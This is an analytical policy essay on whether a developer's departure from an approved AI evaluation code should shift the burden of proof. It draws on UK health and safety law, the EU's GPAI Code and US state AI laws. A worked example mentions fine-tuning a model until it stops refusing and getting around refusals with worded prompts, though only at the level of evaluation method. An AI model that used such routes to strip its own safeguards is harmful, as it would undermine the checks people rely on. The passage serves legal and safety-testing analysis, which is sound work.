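A developer could probably prove that its method found about as much as the code's method if it had enough tasks, an agreed limit and an independent check. This would be easiest for hacking and hardest for biological weapons. Both methods could still miss an ability that a more patient attacker later brought out.

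## Should departure from an AI evaluation code shift the burden of proof?

A rule like section 17 works only if Parliament has first created a binding duty, because otherwise there is no offence for the code to help prove. It also needs a public body with the power to approve the code and keep it current, and a court or tribunal that can decide whether a developer that departed from the code met the duty anyway. Britain has all of this for factories and hotels, but its law imposes no duty to evaluate the most advanced AI models.

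### Britain's missing duty

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, according to IAPP's *King’s Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. Labour won but has not introduced such a bill. The law firm briefing *UK The King’s Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront* (DLA Piper, 2026) reports that the King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's planned legislation, did not mention one. Ministers have instead put AI provisions into bills on other subjects, including the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses try out new technology in controlled conditions.

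In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The AI Security Institute tests these models, but it is not a regulator and relies on companies to cooperate. The committee listed ten gaps in the law. For example, nobody can compel a developer to hand over a model for testing, produce evidence of safety before release or halt a release. The committee thought a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm might be part of the answer, and a code on evaluation could explain how to meet it.

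The British government wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law, and hopes to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to reach that agreement, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected making independent testing before release a legal duty. He feared that companies would respond by withholding their newest models from Britain, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026). Corbett's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026) quotes him as saying that removing the risks is "not as easy" as passing a law.

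That fear is reasonable, since most leading developers are American or Chinese. But many of them offer their models in the EU, which requires evaluation of the most advanced ones. The EU is a much bigger market, so companies may accept rules there that they would refuse in Britain. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee of MPs, thinks Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

The government also has to protect its existing access to AI models. In October the AI minister told Parliament that officials had been working with the companies and the US government to "retain" the institute's access to models before release (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials fear the institute could lose this access if a new regulator is created. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues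 that the government's institute would also lose its standing as a trusted, independent technical body if it became the regulator. To keep the institute out of regulation, some other body would have to approve a code, perhaps on the institute's advice.

The nearest thing to new legislation is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October and is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and water supplies. Narayan said the government was considering how to have near misses involving AI reported. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment tabled on 19 October that would help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen. That would be useful, but it is much less than a duty to evaluate a model before releasing it. Ministers have left room to go further, with Narayan promising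 in Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) to "legislate wherever necessary".

### How far the 1974 Act already reaches

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act applies to some uses of AI. HSE reasons that the Act applies whatever technology an employer uses, because it sets objectives without prescribing how to achieve them. An employer whose use of AI affects health and safety must assess the risks, including cyberattacks, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE plans to publish new guidance on this in 2026/27 but has not announced an approved code.

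Section 6 of the Act comes closest to a duty to evaluate a model. It requires anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies an article for use at work to do whatever testing is necessary to ensure it is safe. In a parliamentary answer from before September 2022, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*, the government confirmed that this covers AI software. The Act does not prescribe particular tests, so suppliers have to develop their own.

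HSE can approve codes for section 6, so it could issue one on testing the software that steers a warehouse robot, and section 17 would apply to that code without new legislation. But section 6 covers articles for use at work, so a prosecutor would struggle to apply it to the developer of a general chatbot that someone used at home to plan a poisoning. A code on dangerous-capability evaluations would need to be based on a broader duty than section 6.

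### The case for making the developer prove it

If Parliament created that duty and a developer skipped a test in the approved code, the best argument for shifting the burden of proof would be that only the developer was in a position to know what the test would have shown. An inspector can examine a machine that an employer has left unguarded, but a skipped test leaves no result to examine. Defence counsel in *AH Ltd* argued that investigators can use their powers to obtain evidence, but a developer's records cover only the tests it ran. Recovering the missing result requires the same version of the model, skilled testers and enough computing time, all of which the developer had when it decided to skip the test.

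Under the ordinary burden of proof, a developer can therefore benefit from its own ignorance. Suppose the code's test costs £200,000 to run and the fine for inadequate evaluation is £20 million. If the prosecution has to prove that the evaluation was inadequate, a developer that never ran the test leaves the prosecution without the result too, and will often be safe. Under section 17, a developer with nothing to show loses. Assuming that a reassuring result would secure an acquittal, running the test is worth the money once the chance of prosecution exceeds

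£200,000 / £20,000,000 = 1%

An alarming result is also useful, because the developer gets it before release. But if the chance of prosecution is far below 1%, the incentive disappears, so a regulator would still have to inspect developers.

Regulators also lack the staff to repeat every test. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan, and the Commission's evaluation unit started with about a third as many. Under a rule like section 17, a regulator could use logs to check whether a developer had followed the code, then spend its time on the departures.

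An opponent could answer that the regulator needs to repeat only the disputed test. That works for an automated hacking test if the regulator can obtain the model. It works less well for a study of whether novices get further with a model's help, which requires recruiting people and may take months. In Britain, the regulator might be unable to obtain the model unless Parliament also gave it a power of access.

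Finally, developers could still use better methods. If a regulation required a particular test, a developer with a better one would have to run both or break the law. Under Section 17, it could run only its own test, as long as it could prove that this was adequate. This would be more useful for tests of hacking ability than for tests on biological weapons, where equivalence is harder to prove.

### Objections, and how well a code could meet them

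Opponents can object that evaluation methods are immature, so a weak test could acquire legal authority and keep it for years, as the Class 0 rating did before the Grenfell Tower fire. Section 17 reduces this danger because following a code does not guarantee an acquittal, so a developer that relied on a test it knew to be poor could still be convicted. The regulator could also limit the approved text to practices that specialists already accept, such as keeping the final test tasks separate from those used for tuning, and put everything else in ordinary guidance. However, the best-established practices are not always the most important. The regulator would also have to withdraw obsolete provisions faster than HSE has usually managed.

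Developers might also focus on satisfying the code rather than on finding dangers. A developer that departs from the code risks having to prove that its own test was adequate, so when in doubt its lawyers will recommend the code's test even if its scientists prefer another. If every developer runs the same test, they will all miss the same things. The code could require some open-ended testing, and the general duty would still oblige a developer to investigate dangers that the code leaves out. But a court can check whether a developer followed a fixed procedure more easily than it can judge whether testers were imaginative enough, so companies are likely to concentrate on the fixed procedures.

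*The AI Act's GPAI Code*, written while the EU's Code was still in draft, raises a similar worry that companies will stop volunteering to do more than the law requires if regulators enforce the extra commitments as strictly as the legal duties. It suggests clearly separating the voluntary commitments from the legal duties, or protecting companies that try in good faith to keep the voluntary ones. A British code could separate them with bold and ordinary type, as HSE does.

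A third objection is that companies could influence what the code says. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some civil society groups accused the AI Office and the experts who drafted the GPAI Code of giving American technology companies privileged access. Such influence would matter more under section 17, because omitting a step that the companies had kept out of the code would raise no presumption.

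Section 16 provides some protection because a minister has to consent to the text. Chatham House recommends that the AI Office and the experts publish an account of the drafting, including how to deal with lobbying, and a British regulator could do the same for its own code. But neither measure would help much if the government depended on the companies' goodwill for early access to their models, because officials would find it hard to insist on a provision the companies disliked. A legal right of access, which the MPs identified as missing, would strengthen the officials' position.

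### How much the presumption of innocence is at stake

The most serious objection to shifting the burden is that a court could convict a developer that may well be innocent. The court in *R v Davies* accepted a reverse burden partly because the prosecution still had to prove a risk. If the offence were simply failing to evaluate a model adequately, a presumption of inadequacy would establish almost all of it, and the prosecution would have to prove little more than that the developer had released a model and skipped a step in the code.

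The size of the shift depends on whether the case is criminal or civil. Let p be the court's probability that the evaluation was inadequate. Courts do not put a figure on being "sure", but suppose it means 95%.

| Type of case | Developer loses under the ordinary burden | Developer loses if the burden shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | If p is at least 95% | If p is at least 50% |
| Civil | If p is above 50% | If p is at least 50% |

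Shifting the burden of proof changes the result of a criminal case whenever p is between 50% and 95%, but changes the result of a civil case only when the evidence is exactly balanced or neither side has produced any. In the worked example with 100 hacking tasks, the developer's method had a 44% chance of being good enough under the strictest limit, which makes p 56%. A criminal court would acquit that developer under the ordinary burden of proof and convict it under section 17, while a civil court would find against it with or without the shift.

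Legislators could therefore avoid most of the unfairness by using civil penalties against companies, with no prospect of prison. They would keep the main benefit, because a developer that skipped a test and had no evidence to offer would still lose the case. Some courts might treat proceedings with large fines as criminal in substance, so the objection would not disappear entirely. Defenders of the shift can also argue, as in *Davies*, that a company chooses to enter a regulated business.

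### Codes that go further than the law

A code can also be unfair if its drafters add to the duty it is supposed to explain. The legal scholar Martin Ebers argued in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the third draft of the GPAI Code did this. The draft called for outside evaluators to assess the most advanced models before release, whereas the AI Act required adversarial testing but not outside testers. It also called on providers to act against copyright infringement by other companies' products built on their models, a duty Ebers found in neither the Act nor EU copyright law.

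Ebers did not argue that these were bad ideas, but objected that a code's only purpose is to clarify the law, and that the Commission would be changing the Act without the legislature if it approved this one. Ebers thought the procedure made matters worse. EU law has detailed rules for writing technical standards but almost none for writing a code of practice, and academics were leading the work without meaningful participation by standards experts, input from the European Parliament or oversight by member states.

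Part of this argument no longer applies. Ebers expected the Commission to approve the Code through an implementing act, which cannot add to the legislation it implements, and expected compliance to bring a presumption of conformity, but neither happened. The final Code also includes exceptions to the requirement for outside evaluators.

Gustavo Gil Gasiola defended the final text in Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), arguing that it could clarify providers' complex and rather vague duties, but acknowledged that outside evaluators remained controversial. Chatham House also counts this clarity among the Code's main achievements. The defence has considerable merit, because nobody can turn "state of the art" into instructions without specifying things that the Act leaves open.

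It is hard to tell whether a provision specifies an existing duty or adds a new one. One test is whether a court that had never seen the code might sometimes require the same step. A court could well decide that a company with no biologists needed outside help to test for biological weapons, so a provision on outside evaluators can specify the duty, at least when it allows exceptions. The complaint about copyright is stronger, because Ebers argued that the duty itself did not exist.

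Section 17 reduces the harm from overreach but does not eliminate it. A British developer that used no outside evaluators could answer that the duty never required any and that its own staff had done the job properly, but it would have to prove this. A regulator writing a code on AI could lessen the problem by stating which part of the duty each provision explains.

### Four rules applied to one skipped test

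The choice of rule matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a law makes it a crime to release an advanced model without evaluating it adequately. A code calls for testers to fine-tune the model until it stops refusing harmful requests, and then to test how well it can attack the control systems of a power station. One developer skips the fine-tuning to release its model three weeks earlier, and its testers instead try to get around the refusals with carefully worded prompts. The developer lets customers fine-tune the model, so an attacker could train it to stop refusing.

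A regulator discovers the omission and brings a case, although nobody has attacked a power station. The developer's expert thinks the prompts brought out nearly everything the model could do. The regulator's expert thinks fine-tuning would have brought out much more. Neither has compared the two methods, and the court finds both experts equally persuasive.

| Rule | What the regulator must produce | What the developer must produce | Who wins |
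|---|---|---|---|
| The code is admissible evidence | Proof beyond reasonable doubt that the evaluation was inadequate | Nothing, though it will want to raise a doubt | Developer |
| Section 17 presumption | Proof that the developer skipped a relevant step | Proof that its evaluation was probably adequate | Regulator |
| Safe harbour | The same proof of inadequacy as under the first rule | Nothing, but it cannot claim the protection | Developer |
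| Duty to explain publicly | Proof that the developer gave no explanation or a false one | A published reason for skipping the step | Developer, if it published one |

When the code is only evidence, the regulator can use it to show that specialists consider fine-tuning important. The court may find this persuasive, but disagreement between experts leaves a reasonable doubt. Under section 17 the developer bears the burden of proof, so it loses if the same disagreement is left unresolved. To win, it would have needed evidence such as a trial on a sample of tasks, showing that fine-tuning added little to what the prompts had already achieved.

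A developer that departs from the code cannot rely on a safe harbour, but the departure does not count against it either. If the law also required developers to record their reasons for using another method, as the Online Safety Act does, failing to keep that record would be a separate breach.

Under a duty to explain, no court decides whether the test was good enough. The developer could publish a one-sentence statement that prompting had given "sufficient coverage". Investors' tolerance of vague explanations under the Corporate Governance Code suggests that the developer might face few consequences for this. A stricter version could require the developer to publish its success rates. Under either version, the omission would at least become public when the model was released, rather than months later in court.

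The results change if the code does not mention fine-tuning. Suppose the developer follows the code exactly, although its own engineers have warned that fine-tuning removes the refusals. A safe harbour protects the developer completely. Under section 17, no presumption arises because the developer has not departed from the code, but the regulator can still try to prove inadequacy, and the engineers' warning would be powerful evidence. The regulator can do the same where the code is only evidence. A duty to explain departures would not require the developer to explain anything.

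### American laws that reward following outside guidance

Legislators in the United States have mostly offered developers protection for following outside guidance, rather than making departure count against them. California's SB 813 is the clearest example. The version Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have let the state's attorney general authorise private organisations to certify AI models. Developers would have had a defence if sued for injury or damage caused by a certified model. This resembles a safe harbour, except that private bodies would write the standards and compete for developers' business, so a body with lenient standards might attract more customers. The bill stalled and had not passed when the 2025 session ended.

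The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans certain intentional uses of AI, such as encouraging people to harm themselves, and the state's attorney general enforces it. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's risk management framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. It also has a defence if it discovers the violation through adversarial testing.

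The Texas defence is a narrow safe harbour. A company that followed NIST's framework carefully but learned of the violation from a newspaper could not use the defence on that basis. This gives companies a reason to look for problems, which an ordinary safe harbour does not. But NIST's framework describes how to organise risk management and leaves the choice of tests largely to the company, so a court could find it hard to decide what counts as substantial compliance.

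Colorado's 2024 law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending contained a similar defence with tougher conditions. A company had to discover the violation, correct it and otherwise comply with NIST's framework, a comparable international standard or another framework the attorney general had designated. The company had to prove all this, so the law, like section 17, placed a burden on the defendant. But that burden fell only on a company that claimed the defence, and a company that ignored NIST's framework was not presumed to have broken the law. The legislature postponed the law from February to 30 June 2026 and then moved to replace it with a narrower one, so the defence may never be used.

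Neither state wrote its defence for dangerous-capability evaluations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is closer to the subject and resembles a duty to explain publicly. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing, among other things, how they take account of national and international standards and industry best practice. A developer can satisfy that requirement with a weak approach, but it must then follow its published framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not.
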